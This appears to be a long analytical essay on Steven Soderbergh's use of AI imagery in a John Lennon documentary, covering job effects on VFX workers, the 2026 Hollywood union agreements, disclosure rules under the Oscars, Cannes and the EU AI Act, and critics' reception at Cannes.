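People Matters' *Layoffs hit Hollywood* linked studios' growing use of AI to the loss of 6,700 film and sound jobs in Los Angeles County in the year to May 2026. Its evidence was a claim from a cryptocurrency news site that AI could reduce animation costs by up to 90 percent. Even if that were true, it wouldn't show that AI caused any of those job losses.

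### What effects artists and animators report

Employment figures can miss changes that have only just begun, so interviews with the people who do the work are also useful. In *The Limits of Disruption* (2026), Narayan, Nairn and colleagues found that AI helped VFX artists mainly with early ideas and quick tests. It was much less useful for the images in the finished film, because effects companies need repeatable results and shots that match one another. Legal risk was also a concern. The study draws on 26 news articles from the first half of 2025 and just twelve interviews, so it can't show how common these experiences are.

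The Lennon documentary is an exception to this pattern because Soderbergh put AI images in the finished film. His warships will have to match from shot to shot, which gives effects artists some protection from losing work as long as the software has trouble keeping images consistent.

Otis College interviewed more than 20 creative workers in California, and none described AI replacing an entire role. People still spend time supervising the software, which the study calls an "automation tax". In post-production, the workers found AI most reliable for tasks with a clear right answer, such as removing wires, logging footage and rotoscoping (tracing a moving object to separate it from the background). Beginners often do these tasks, so fewer people may get a start in the business even while experienced artists keep their jobs.

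Many film companies already use AI. In national survey data cited by Otis College, 43 percent of film and sound recording businesses said they had used it in the previous two weeks, compared with 20 percent of all businesses. But the survey counts any use, and several production studios told the researchers they used AI mainly for office work such as email and billing.

Global figures for effects work don't show a collapse either. VFX Voice reported that the VFX and animation business grew 9.3 percent in the second half of 2024 and shrank 7.6 percent in the first half of 2025, for a gain of 1 percent over the year. With swings that large, a modest effect from AI could go unnoticed, whether it added work or took it away.

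Forecasts have been gloomier than the figures. In late 2023, consultants surveyed 300 entertainment executives for groups including The Animation Guild. The resulting forecast was that by 2026 AI would affect about 118,500 American film, television and animation jobs enough for employers to combine, replace or eliminate them, or 21.4 percent of the total (Animation Magazine, 2024). This is difficult to check because an employer can combine two jobs without anyone recording AI as the reason. But executives decide whom to hire, so their expectations in 2023 are at least a sign of what some of them were willing to do.

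### What the 2026 union agreements cover

The A.V. Club's *Steven Soderbergh embraces AI while releasing a film about art forgery* complained that Soderbergh had spoken "in the middle of labor negotiations" over AI. That was roughly right. Fortune (2026) reported that the writers had reached a tentative deal with the studios on April 4, days before his interview appeared, but they had not voted on it. The actors had no deal, and the directors, whose union Soderbergh belongs to, did not start talks until May 11. All three unions had ratified four-year agreements by the summer.

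Members of the Writers Guild of America (WGA) approved their agreement on April 24 with 90.38 percent in favor (WGA, 2026). It keeps the protections that writers won in 2023. For example, a studio can't require a writer to use AI, and it must tell a writer if material it hands over was made with AI. The WGA's summary of the new terms lists one new requirement, that companies notify the union if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss the license, including payment, but the companies don't have to agree to pay anything.

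The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, got the most detailed terms, many of them on digital replicas, and Screen Daily reported that 91.4 percent of voters approved them. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), existing protections now also apply when a studio builds a replica from ordinary film footage without scanning the actor. During a strike, studios can't use a replica that requires the actor's consent if the actor could refuse to work. From July 2027, new productions will also need an actor's consent to use a replica to dub them into another language.

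The agreement has separate rules for "synthetics", which are AI-generated characters that look like real performers but aren't based on any identifiable person. A producer who wants to use one in a human role must notify the union, bargain over it and show that it brings "significant additional value" to the film, including when compared with a digital replica of a real actor. If the producer breaks these rules, the union can seek damages greater than an actor's pay for the role.

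TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reported that the union and the studios didn't define "significant additional value". The union had been expected to ask for a payment every time a studio used a synthetic performer, nicknamed the "Tilly Tax" after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, but the studios would not consider it. The union hopes that the delay, which it estimates at about a month, and the risk of losing in arbitration will discourage producers instead.

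The war film could be a borderline case under that wording. If AI fills the decks of distant warships with sailors, background actors might otherwise have played them. But the sailors may be too small on screen to give a clear impression of real performers, in which case the rules might not apply.

**Directors.** The agreement that the Directors Guild of America announced it had ratified on June 26 still requires a person to do directors' work, and it gives directors control over any AI-generated footage in their films. The DGA's *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026), a guide for television directors, says "footage is footage", whether it comes from a camera or a computer. TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details* reported that studios must also tell a director, while negotiating the job, whether and how they plan to use AI. The studios refused to share revenue from licensing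 films to AI companies, arguing that they hadn't yet worked out how to earn any.

These terms would help a director whose studio wanted to force AI on a film, but not an effects artist whose director wants to use it. If a studio funds the war film, the agreement will give Soderbergh more control over his AI warships and won't determine who, if anyone, is paid to build them.

### Workers the agreements leave out

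Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* describes the three unions as "above-the-line", the industry's term for the writers, directors, actors and producers at the top of a film's budget. Most other crew members work under separate agreements. IATSE, the union for most American film crews, negotiated its main agreement in 2024. Under that agreement, employers can't make members write AI prompts in a way that puts other covered workers out of a job. The Animation Guild, which is part of IATSE, won the right to be notified and consulted about AI that year, but not the minimum staffing levels some members wanted. Both agreements expire at the end of July 2027.

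Many VFX artists have no union agreement. Narayan and colleagues describe the VFX industry as "largely non-unionised", with short contracts, unpaid overtime and work that moves easily between countries. Some artists employed directly by Marvel and Disney voted to join IATSE in 2023, but a studio can send the effects work for a sea battle to an outside company in Vancouver, London or Mumbai whose staff have no union protection. That company could use AI to make the ships with a third of the usual artists, and the unions that negotiated in 2026 would have no say.

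## What must filmmakers disclose about AI?

Soderbergh told audiences about the AI in his Lennon documentary weeks before it premiered in May 2026, though as far as the public record shows, no rule required him to. European Union law has required filmmakers to disclose some realistic AI images since August 2, but most of the images in his film are probably too strange for the rule to cover. His disclosure falls short mainly of his own standard of "total transparency", because neither he nor Meta has named the AI model, described its training data or published the terms of their deal.

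### "My own whistle blower"

At Cannes, the Associated Press asked Soderbergh why he had been so open about AI. He said that outside the arts, people don't realize how much others use AI to manipulate them, because "they're not telling", and the truth comes out later through a whistleblower. "I'm like my own whistle blower," he said. He felt he owed people the best version of his art and "total transparency about how I'm doing it", and he similarly told ArtReview that all he owes anybody is "good work and the truth".

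Soderbergh deserves some credit for disclosing his use of AI. Nobody appears to have leaked the AI images before he described them to Filmmaker Magazine in April, and he could probably have kept quiet until the premiere. Keeping quiet would have been in his interest, since experiments by Horton, White and Iyengar suggest that an AI label lowers people's opinion of a work. Directors can avoid that effect by hiding their use of AI, so the industry can't rely on everyone to disclose it voluntarily.

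The comparison with a whistleblower is still generous. Frances Haugen gave journalists thousands of internal documents from Facebook (now Meta) in 2021, revealing things the company wanted to hide. Soderbergh chose what to reveal and when, and at first he didn't mention Meta.

### Images meant to fool people

In a Deadline interview quoted by The Independent, Soderbergh contrasted his documentary with AI images made to "fool somebody or manipulate them". He said that in the documentary "it's obvious that it is AI", and that the images do the same job as VFX or any other non-photographic technology.

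This is a sensible moral line, because a viewer who watches a black rose turn into a dance routine won't form a false belief about Lennon's life. But an image can be obviously artificial without being obviously AI. Someone might know that no camera filmed a winking caveman and still assume that an animator drew it. People who worry about animators' jobs, or about AI companies training on other people's films, would want to know the difference, and they can't tell from the strangeness of the picture. Soderbergh needs a label or a credit to inform these viewers.

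Some of the images may not be obviously artificial. TheWrap's critic described lovers caressing, which could pass for stock footage in a film that is mostly archival material. A viewer might take the imaginary footage of Napoleon for a clip from an old costume drama. Such mistakes were probably rare at Cannes, since Kenigsberg thought the AI art "almost invariably looks bogus and wrong". But the critics already knew about the AI, and better software will make more convincing images, which by Soderbergh's reasoning would be less honest.

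Soderbergh also has an artistic reason to disclose his use of AI, because his joke with the crying babies works only if viewers know the babies aren't real.

### Pictures as evidence

Documentaries raise a special problem because viewers treat the pictures as evidence. If a documentary shows a photograph of Lennon making breakfast, viewers reasonably conclude that he did, but they don't assume that a drama with an actor playing Lennon shows what his kitchen looked like. The Archival Producers Alliance (APA) represents people who find and license old material for documentaries. In PBS's *Archival Producers Alliance Develops Guidelines for AI Use in Documentaries*, its founders describe viewers' trust as the belief that "what is being presented as truth is in fact true".

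False pictures can also spread, because documentary makers reuse material from one another's films and might copy a fake in good faith. Axios' *The fight to keep documentaries real* (2024) quotes an open letter from late 2023, in which more than 100 people in the field warned that "the commingling of real and unreal taints all of it". A fake photograph could make viewers doubt the genuine ones beside it.

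The archival photographs that Soderbergh altered are a more serious concern than the winking caveman, which viewers are unlikely to mistake for a documentary record of 1980. Viewers can recognize a watercolor effect, but they might not notice a smaller change to a picture of Lennon. Soderbergh hasn't explained which photographs he changed or how.

### The voice of Anthony Bourdain

The best-known earlier dispute about AI in a documentary was over an imitation of Anthony Bourdain's voice in Morgan Neville's *Roadrunner* (2021). The film is about Bourdain, a chef and television host who died by suicide in 2018. Neville wanted to use three passages that Bourdain had written, but he had no recording of Bourdain saying them, so he had a software company train a model on hours of Bourdain's speech to generate the lines. One passage came from an email in which Bourdain asked a friend, the artist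 David Choe, whether he was happy.

The film gave viewers no sign that these lines were artificial. Neville revealed it as the film was opening, when Helen Rosner of The New Yorker asked how he had obtained a recording of Bourdain reading the email. He told her that viewers probably wouldn't be able to identify the other lines, and joked that there could be an ethics panel about it later. He told GQ that he had checked with Bourdain's literary executor and his widow, Ottavia Busia-Bourdain, but she publicly denied having said that Bourdain would have been fine with it.

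Neville could fairly reply that he hadn't invented any of Bourdain's words, but the filmmakers used software to add tone and pauses that the email didn't have. Listeners use these to judge whether a man asking about happiness is teasing, tired or desperate, and they would listen for this especially closely in a film about someone who killed himself.

Soderbergh's film is much more honest than Neville's. Lennon's and Ono's voices come from the 1980 tape, and most of the AI images couldn't be mistaken for a record of real events. Neville's three short passages were more misleading than Soderbergh's ten minutes of roses and cavemen, so the amount of AI in a film is a poor guide to whether it deceives people. Soderbergh's 10 percent figure is useful, but it doesn't show that his film is honest.

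Both directors disclosed their use of AI in interviews, but someone who streams the Lennon documentary years after its release probably won't have read the interview in Filmmaker Magazine.

### The documentary profession's guidelines

Rachel Antell, an APA director, is an archival producer whose credits include *Crip Camp*. In 2023, she joked with her producing partner about the day generative AI would do their jobs, according to Nieman Lab's *Documentary filmmakers publish new AI ethics guidelines. Are news broadcasters next?* (2024). The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Archival Producers Alliance* reports that Stephanie Jenkins, another APA director, found that producers were already experimenting with AI to make fake historical footage and artifacts, often without telling anyone.

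The APA published its guidelines in September 2024. It had more than 300 members by then, according to PetaPixel's *Guidelines Aim to Help Documentary Filmmakers Using Generative AI Tools* (2024). The guidelines are voluntary and don't reject generative AI. They recommend that a production keep a cue sheet, like the one it keeps for music, with details of the AI software used for each image or sound. Options for informing audiences include on-screen labels, an explanation in the narration, and credits for AI tools like those for archives and music.

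PetaPixel also discusses *What Jennifer Did* (2024), a Netflix true-crime documentary in which viewers noticed that some photographs of its subject had the misshapen hands and objects typical of AI. A producer said that the pictures of her were real and that the filmmakers had altered the backgrounds to protect a source. That may be a good reason to alter a photograph, but the filmmakers could have disclosed the changes in a few words on screen.

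The APA's directors told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that they had written the guidelines so that they wouldn't need updating. They have since added a Tool Kit for tracking synthetic material and listing it in the end credits, which the Producers Guild of America's *Spotlight on Work of the Archival Producers Alliance* (2025) covers. The *Spotlight* also describes a film whose director, Haley Watson, wanted her subject, Jaime, to read from old diaries. Jaime had since transitioned, and hormones had changed their voice. Watson thought of recreating the earlier voice with AI and involved Jaime throughout the process, whereas Neville couldn't ask Bourdain about *Roadrunner* because Bourdain had died.

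The AI sequences in the Lennon film satisfy the APA's main concern, since most of them don't imitate historical material. It is unclear whether Soderbergh kept a cue sheet, which would fit on a few pages even with more than a hundred AI shots. He has said the tools came from Meta but hasn't named them publicly, so outside the film's credits he hasn't met the recommendation to credit them.

### The Oscars and Cannes

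The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences announced new rules on May 1, about two weeks before the Lennon premiere, in *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026). An acting role is now eligible only if it appears in the film's legal billing and a human demonstrably performed it, with consent. Screenplays must have human authors. If a film uses generative AI in other ways, the Academy may ask for more information about "the nature of the use and human authorship".

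*Most mainstream films already use AI* (Binns and Thomas, 2026) points out that the Academy's new rules don't ban AI. Academy voters can judge for themselves how far humans directed the creative work. The Academy says AI tools "neither help nor harm the chance of a nomination" (Newsday, 2026). The rules also don't require filmmakers to tell the public anything. A filmmaker may have to answer the Academy's questions, but the Academy has not promised to publish the answers.

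The acting and writing rules hardly matter for the Lennon film, which has no acted roles and takes most of its words from an interview. If the Academy asked about AI, Soderbergh could easily explain why he used it, but he would have a harder time proving human authorship without records of who chose and corrected each image. The Academy may never ask, because a feature needs a qualifying theatrical release during 2026, and there is no public sign that his film has had one. The final deadline for documentary features was October 15.

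Reports on the Cannes policy conflict. McTaggart (2026), in *Films will need AI labels, warns Cannes boss*, reported that the festival had banned AI from the competition for the Palme d'Or. Film Stories' *Cannes 2026 and the unanswered question about AI in cinema* (2026) reported that only certain kinds of AI keep a film out of competition. But Newsday reported that the festival was not banning AI from its selections. Thierry Frémaux, the festival's director, also said the festival would have watched a film made entirely with AI if someone had submitted one.

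The Festival de Cannes' main regulations, *Feature Films in Official Selection* (2026), do not ban AI or mention it in any of their 14 articles. Filmmakers must also meet separate preselection conditions, which could restrict its use. A ban limited to the competition wouldn't have affected Soderbergh's film, because it was a Special Screening.

None of these reports describes a duty to tell festival audiences about AI, and the festival's synopsis of the Lennon film doesn't mention AI. The clearest error in the synopsis, its promise of a complete interview, is unrelated to AI.

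McTaggart and AFP (2026) both reported that Frémaux described a label for films made without AI, like the ones on organic wine, although McTaggart's headline suggests he wanted warning labels on AI films. A London distributor, The Mise en Scène Company, already uses a "No AI Used" label. This would help people who want to avoid AI altogether, but they would learn little from it about other films. A film without the label might contain ten minutes of AI-generated dream images or an entirely artificial cast.

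### The European Union's labeling duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines more broadly than most people do. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026. Amendments in July postponed other parts of the Act but not this one, according to the law firm COBALT. Companies that provide AI generators have a separate duty to mark their output so that software can detect it. Providers of generators already on the market had until December 2 to do this, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

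The European Commission (2026) published guidelines on these duties on July 20. An AI-generated or AI-altered image, video or sound is a deepfake if it closely resembles an existing person, object, place, entity or event and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. "Existing" includes things that could plausibly exist or have existed. The filmmaker's intentions don't affect whether something counts as a deepfake, whereas Soderbergh's distinction depends partly on whether somebody means to deceive.

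Under these guidelines, Soderbergh wouldn't have to label the black rose. The Commission excludes images that defy nature and can't mislead anyone, such as a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower. The caveman is a plausible human, but viewers know nobody filmed one. The lovers and the babies are harder cases, because people like them could exist. The Commission also expects filmmakers to consider everyone likely to see the film, including children and older people who may be easier to fool. If the lovers look enough like real footage, they could count as a deepfake.

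The type of film matters too. The Commission thinks AI backgrounds and special effects in ordinary movies are unlikely to mislead audiences, who expect such things, but that untruthful pictures of people, places or events in documentaries are likely to be a problem.

As a result, EU law may be easier on the war film than on the Lennon documentary. The Commission includes a movie with real actors in front of AI-generated historical buildings among its examples of what isn't a deepfake. AI warships behind a real deck would be very similar, even though Soderbergh needs them to look completely real. Treating the war film more leniently is reasonable if the aim is to prevent deception, since people who buy a ticket to a war film don't expect footage from 1898. But there would be no label to inform them that AI had done work that effects artists usually do.

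The Act requires filmmakers to disclose deepfakes even in works that are "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional, but it lets them do so in a less intrusive way that doesn't spoil the work. The European Commission also offers a voluntary code of practice with advice on labels. For a film in a cinema, the disclosure could go in the credits, in a leaflet or on the ticket. End credits fit poorly with the Act, though, because it requires disclosure no later than when viewers first see the deepfake.

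A documentary can sometimes qualify for the exception, but the European Commission interprets it strictly. If a deepfake is both informative and creative, the ordinary labeling rules apply. Soderbergh could plausibly argue that his dream images are purely creative. To be safe, he could put a small label on any realistic sequence.

The disclosure duty had not begun when the film screened in France in May. Releasing the film in the EU now could bring it under the Act, even though its makers are American, because the Act covers AI output used there. It is less certain how the Act applies to images Soderbergh finished before August. Whoever used the AI system is responsible for disclosure, and that could be Soderbergh or Meta.

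### What Soderbergh has and hasn't disclosed

| Question | Public answer | Known since |
|---|---|---|
| Did he use AI, and why? | Yes, for abstract passages | By April 8 |
| How much of the film is AI? | About 10 percent | By April 8 |
| Who supplied the tools? | Meta | Early May |
| Does AI imitate Lennon? | No | Early May |
| What were the prompts? | A few examples | May 16 |
| Which images are AI? | Examples, but no full list | May |
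| Does the film label or credit them? | Unclear | |
| Which model did he use? | Not disclosed | |
| What was in its training data? | Not disclosed | |
| What were the terms with Meta? | Tools and help to finish the film, but no sum or contract | Early May |
| What software altered the photographs? | Not disclosed | |

Soderbergh did well at disclosing the facts that matter most for avoiding deception. Before the premiere, anyone who followed the news could have known that the film contained AI images, roughly how many, and that none of them was meant to depict Lennon.

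It is less clear what viewers can learn about the use of AI from the film itself. Meta is the film's presenter, so its name probably appears in the credits, but a credit would show only that Meta was involved, not which images its software made. The reviews don't mention captions on the AI sequences. This is weak evidence that there were none, since critics who disliked the images might well have mentioned any captions.

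Soderbergh's openness is of limited use without information about the training data. People who think it is wrong to train AI on films without permission can't tell whether their objection applies to the crying babies, because they don't know what training data Meta used. Disclosing a practice doesn't make it fair to others, but it should at least give people enough information to judge whether it is.

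Soderbergh's terms with Meta matter because he has defended AI in so many interviews. Documentary Magazine's *Cannes 2026* (2026) describes the film as "Funded by Meta" but doesn't explain how. Soderbergh hasn't said whether he agreed to promote Meta's tools, or whether the company may use his notes to improve them. Neither arrangement would be scandalous, but readers weighing his claim that AI was necessary would want to know about either one.

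Some of the gaps may have innocent explanations. Companies often require people who test unreleased software to keep the details confidential, and Soderbergh may not know what Meta trained the model on. But a director who promises total transparency could at least say if he signed such an agreement, or if he asked about the training data and Meta wouldn't tell him. If the film has no label yet, he could add a card at the beginning for almost nothing.

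## What did commentators and film critics make of it?

Most commentators who wrote about Soderbergh's AI images in April 2026 objected on principle, since they had not seen any. The critics who watched the Lennon film at Cannes in May enjoyed the conversation, disagreed about the film as a whole and mostly disliked the AI sequences. Their reviews don't support his claim that AI gave the better result, but festival critics are a small group, and they had heard about the AI before they saw the film.

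### Objections before anyone had seen the film

Kotaku accused Soderbergh of being "a little coy" about why people were angry. He had told Variety that he was scared only of things he didn't understand, which seemed to imply that his critics were just nervous about a new technology. Kotaku replied that the argument was about "ethics and legality". It said AI companies build their models from plagiarized work and want governments to waive copyright law for them. This was a fair reply, because a person can know exactly how a model works and still think its makers should have paid for the training material.

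Kotaku also called the technology a commercial flop, since OpenAI had just closed its Sora video service after losing a million dollars a day. That is more of a problem for investors than for Soderbergh, because a tool can lose money for its maker and still be useful to a director.

The A.V. Club published four critical articles about Soderbergh and AI before the festival. Responding to the Variety interview, it singled out his remark that he would once have needed an expensive effects house and no longer did. It called this "a pretty good summation of why other people are threatened", and added that animation would have suited the period anyway.

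In its article about art forgery, The A.V. Club argued more broadly that even a little AI can damage a film's reputation. It gave the example of *Late Night With the Devil*, an independent horror film that used three AI images between scenes. The filmmakers later altered the images, but the film's good word of mouth had already suffered. Whatever Soderbergh thinks of the ethics, the example is a practical warning for him, since he wants to use a lot of AI in a war film.

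Both publications also raised concerns about the water and energy that data centers use. The A.V. Club noted that water is already a sensitive subject in Hollywood's region. Neither publication estimated how much a film like Soderbergh's would need, so it is hard to know how much the objection applies to ten minutes of video rather than to the AI industry as a whole.

In an interview, Soderbergh compared AI with ordinary computer graphics. The A.V. Club objected in early May that a Lennon made with computer graphics would be almost as creepy as one made with AI. But the film contains no such recreation, and Soderbergh had denied in the same interview that he was bringing Lennon back to life.

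### Salon and *The Christophers*

Salon's *Steven Soderbergh’s AI contradiction* argued that Soderbergh's new film was evidence against him. In *The Christophers*, the forger Lori tells the old painter Julian that she can see where he was going through the motions in his later portraits: "The lightness was forced, and the joy was a lie." He was copying his earlier style after the lover who inspired it left him, and his brushstrokes became inconsistent and his lines harsher.

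Salon took the film to mean that art imitating a style is hollow. It also described generative AI as "mere mimicry", so by its reasoning a director who believed his own film's message would not use it. In Salon's account of the ending, Lori and Julian learn that with patience and "a human touch" she can finish his portraits without forging them.

Lori's speech is awkward evidence, because the hollow imitations she describes are Julian's later portraits, in which he copied his own work. A human hand was not enough to make them good. Soderbergh has also said that *The Christophers* was his attempt at a John Schlesinger film. If imitating a style always produced "emotionless posturing", the film Salon admired would be empty too.

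Critics also disagreed about the film's message. The A.V. Club thought that it ends by "embracing a work of murky authorship, authenticity be damned", which is nearly the opposite of Salon's reading and would suit Soderbergh well. Ed Solomon wrote the script, so the film may not express Soderbergh's beliefs under either reading.

Salon's argument about permission is better. In its reading, Lori's work stops being a forgery because Julian gives her his blessing. But AI companies can train a model to imitate an artist without asking the artist's permission. This objection doesn't depend on whether human brushstrokes have a special quality or whether the resulting picture is any good.

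Salon also suggested an alternative to AI for the war film, citing Mona Fastvold's elaborately choreographed sequence aboard a real ship in *The Testament of Ann Lee*, which cost only $10 million. That approach would work well for scenes on deck, but Soderbergh already thinks he can build a deck. He wants AI for the other ships, which Fastvold's example doesn't address.

### Techdirt's defense

Techdirt replied to Salon on May 5, shortly before the festival. It conceded that AI's output is mimicry and "devoid of humanity", and said anyone relying on it to create art was on a fool's mission. But it said a director could use AI for components of a larger work, with "an artist calling the shots". It compared this to digital editing, which made cutting a film much easier without taking the soul out of it.

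The comparison with digital editing is limited, because digital editing changed how editors arranged pictures that other people had filmed, whereas Soderbergh's software supplied the pictures. Computer graphics would be a closer precedent. Techdirt also mentioned them, noting that a film can have beautiful effects and still be bad.

Techdirt praised Soderbergh for "limited, targeted uses" of AI, which describes the Lennon documentary reasonably well. But the Salon passage it quoted also mentioned "a lot of AI" for the war film, and Techdirt mocked Salon's next few words without discussing that larger plan. Techdirt did concede that he might use the tool and make something that would "suck out loud".

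Some of Techdirt's readers were not persuaded. One compared Soderbergh to Snoop Dogg promoting NFTs, the digital collectibles that were briefly fashionable, and thought that a famous name proved nothing about the technology. The comparison is unkind, but the defense is weak on this point. Soderbergh's reputation is a reason to look at what he made, but none of it was available to see in early May.

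### The verdict at Cannes

Soderbergh expected the film to answer many of the objections. MusicRadar quoted him telling Deadline that "once you've seen the movie, you go, 'Oh, of course.'" But the Associated Press reported that critics had "overwhelmingly slammed" the AI parts.

Opinion of the film as a whole was more evenly divided. In June 2026, ten of the 18 reviews on Rotten Tomatoes were favorable, giving the film a score of 56 percent. If one of the other eight had been favorable, the score would have been 61 percent, just above the 60 percent the site requires to call a film "fresh". No audience ratings had appeared.

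The reviews range from warm to furious. The Playlist's *‘John Lennon, The Last Interview’ Review* (2026) gave the film an A-minus. Max Borg's review for Next Best Picture gave it four out of ten, and The A.V. Club's *Ruin a Beatles documentary with AI?* (2026) called it "a shit sandwich". Luke Hicks's review for The Film Stage was in between, and called the criticism of the AI "both accurate and overwrought".

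| Review | Rating | The film | The AI sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Playlist | A− | Absorbing and moving | Brief and mostly harmless |
| TheWrap | None | Often thrilling, well edited | Part of the film's style |
| Documentary Magazine | None | Charming | Filler, but no cause for outrage |
| The Film Stage | None | Minor, but fascinating for fans | Sometimes good, sometimes dreadful |
| Rolling Stone UK | 3/5 | Revealing | Out of place |
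| The People's Movies | 3 stars | Deeply moving | Unnecessary |
| Screen Daily | None | Poignant but uneven | Ugly and distracting |
| The Film Verdict | None | Well made but superfluous | A distraction at best |
| Next Best Picture | 4/10 | Riveting audio, poor filmmaking | "Quite appalling" |
| The A.V. Club | None | Awful even without AI | Make it worse |

None of these critics preferred the AI sequences to the rest of the film. But they had other complaints too, most of them unrelated to the AI images, so the 56 percent isn't a score for the AI. Hicks said the new interviews with the radio crew were like being cornered at a party by someone with a celebrity story. Rolling Stone UK found it ironic that Lennon's voice far outweighs Ono's in a film where he talks about learning from feminism, and Jane Crowther of Hollywood Authentic also regretted how quickly Ono disappears.

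### Ugly, or just too obvious?

The most common complaint about the AI sequences was that they were banal. Rotten Tomatoes quotes Vikram Murthi of IndieWire, who gave the film a C and compared the images to "the type of slop that gullible Boomers share on Facebook", though he granted that Soderbergh had put more thought into his images.

Some of the banality came from the ideas, not the use of AI. A hand-drawn Napoleon would have been just as "clunkingly literal" as the AI-generated one Screen Daily disliked. Hicks objected that some images linger too long and repeat themselves, but an editor could fix that whether the images were AI-generated or hand-drawn.

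Critics also objected to how AI video looks. The A.V. Club disliked the "waxy figures" and "plasticized sheen", and Borg felt the unease people often get from figures that are almost but not quite human. Hand-made animation can be ugly too, but usually not in this way, because a drawing isn't meant to look like a photograph of a person. Better software might remove the sheen without making the ideas any less obvious.

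The A.V. Club's critic also thought that "one can practically guess the prompts" behind the later sequences. This complaint falls between the two kinds. An animator given the same dull instruction would have to decide how to draw every line, and some of those decisions might be interesting. A video model also fills in what the prompt leaves out, but it tends to use whatever is most typical of its training material unless someone directs it otherwise.

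The cavemen divided people more than any other image. The Playlist found the one it described "comical by design". Hicks thought the muscular models, who wink as if they were in a perfume ad, "couldn't be in poorer taste", especially over a passage about Lennon's own misogyny. If Soderbergh was making fun of men proud of being brutes, the resemblance to a perfume ad may have been the joke. A cartoon might have made that clearer, because viewers would know that someone chose to exaggerate the muscles, which they can't be sure of with an AI image.

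### Distracting from the voices

Several critics found that the AI imagery distracted from the interview. Screen Daily called the additions "elaborately distracting", and The A.V. Club complained that strange figures and swirling shapes competed with the last moments of the conversation. Borg suggested waiting to stream the film, so that viewers can look away from the screen and enjoy the interview.

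This objection applies fully to hand-made animation. Beautiful drawings might distract people even more, because they would be worth looking at. The objection also applies to much of the archival material, which changes so often that TheWrap placed it on the line between "exciting and exhausting". TheWrap thought Soderbergh stayed on the right side, and noted that he slows the pictures down near the end, when the songs take over.

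The critics who found the AI images most distracting usually also found them ugly, so the two complaints are hard to separate. Hicks comes closest to separating them. He found the images "not too distracting" most of the time and thought the flowers and shifting lights occasionally worked rather well. That suggests the audience can follow what Lennon and Ono say while images play, as long as the images are unobtrusive.

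### Wrong for Lennon

Crowther thought Lennon, as a "hands-on creative", would probably not have liked the AI. The Film Verdict guessed that the Beatles might well embrace the technology if they were active today, since they had experimented eagerly in the studio. The A.V. Club's Cannes review mentioned artificial double tracking, a studio technique that spared Lennon from singing the same part twice, and concluded that nobody can know what he would have thought.

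The A.V. Club recalled that in 2023 the surviving Beatles used AI to clean up Lennon's voice on an old demo tape so that they could finish the song "Now and Then". They were recovering something Lennon had sung, whereas Soderbergh added pictures that Lennon and Ono had nothing to do with, so the song is weak evidence about whether Lennon would have accepted them.

The A.V. Club had a more specific objection, which doesn't depend on guessing what Lennon would have liked. Lennon describes going to Ono's exhibition, climbing a ladder and looking through a spyglass at a tiny "Yes" on the ceiling. The film illustrates the story with stretched photographs and swimming letters, which the critic attributed to AI. Ono's piece works because the visitor has to climb up and look, and then finds one small word. The busy effects miss what was good about it. A human animator could have made the same mistake,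 although having to draw the letters by hand might have encouraged restraint.

### An advertisement for Meta

The A.V. Club's critic called the documentary "an AI sales pitch" in disguise. Borg made the point more cautiously, writing that Meta's place in the end credits blurred the line between art and corporate advertising "whether Soderbergh intended it or not".

The two reviews may overstate Meta's formal role. Borg reported that the credits list Meta as a production company, and The A.V. Club wrote that Meta produced the film. But The Film Verdict and Screen Daily name Mishpookah Entertainment Group and Sugar23 as the production companies, with Meta as "technology partner". The A.V. Club also offered "Because Meta paid him a ton of money" as the obvious explanation for the film's use of AI, though it found that answer unsatisfying. There is no public evidence that Soderbergh received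 such a payment.

Borg's version of the complaint would hold even if the images were wonderful, because Meta supplied the tools, got its name on a Cannes premiere and used the film in its publicity. The same objection would apply to hand-made animation if someone with something to sell had paid for it. The film seems to have done badly as advertising, though, since most reviewers came away disliking Meta's product.

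### Critics could not always tell what was AI

The Playlist reported that some passages use animation and others use AI, and that apart from two examples they were "largely indistinguishable". The Film Verdict's credits list BigStar Motion Design for motion graphics and design, so designers using ordinary software may have made some of what critics blamed on AI.

Borg wrote that AI makes some of the old photographs move a little. If he is right, Soderbergh's figure of 10 percent probably leaves out some of the AI in the film, and the software altered real pictures of Lennon and Ono as well as generating new ones. But designers have made photographs move without AI for decades, by cutting a person out of the background and sliding the two layers at different speeds. Neither Borg nor The A.V. Club's critic, who described stretched photographs, explained how he could tell AI from the older technique.

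BigStar's credit also complicates Soderbergh's statement that he had no money to hire anybody, since the production evidently used a design company for something. BigStar may only have made titles and added color to photographs, which would cost far less than ten minutes of animation, or it may have worked with Meta on the AI sequences.

### Did AI give the better result?

Two critics suggested they would have preferred more archival material, the alternative Soderbergh had rejected. The People's Movies argued that the photographs and footage "would have been more than enough to carry the film emotionally". Crowther thought it was a shame that the personal pictures run out near the end and AI takes their place.

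The harshest review partly supports Soderbergh's reasoning. The A.V. Club found the archival material repetitive and thought it slowed the conversation, so its critic probably wouldn't have wanted another ten minutes of it. Soderbergh may have been right that the film needed a change at those moments but chosen the wrong replacement.

Soderbergh's use of AI fared best with critics where a real shoot would have been unpleasant. The Playlist was unsettled by an image of children in military-style gear but found it easy to understand why he might not have wanted to film real children. That was about as close as any of these critics came to reacting with "Oh, of course". TheWrap was the most positive about the sequences in general and credited AI with contributing to the film's "fabric and the style", but did not go as far as calling it the best available choice.

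The critics may have been harder on the images because they knew AI had made them. Guillermo del Toro had shouted "Fuck AI!" to a cheering festival audience a few days earlier, and The A.V. Club opened its review with that story. The critics had also heard one another's opinions. Rolling Stone UK mentioned other Cannes reviewers' objections, and Hicks mentioned the bad press and the talk at the festival. The eighteen reviews were therefore not fully independent of one another.

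Prejudice against AI can't explain everything the critics wrote, however, because several of them liked some of the AI images much more than others. Screen Daily's critic thought the best ones resembled expensive versions of the surreal record sleeves that Hipgnosis designed for Pink Floyd, and Hicks was happy with the flowers. Borg, who disliked the sequences most, praised a Swiss documentary, *Social Landscapes*, for using the ugliness of AI pictures to make a point about how social media distorts real places.

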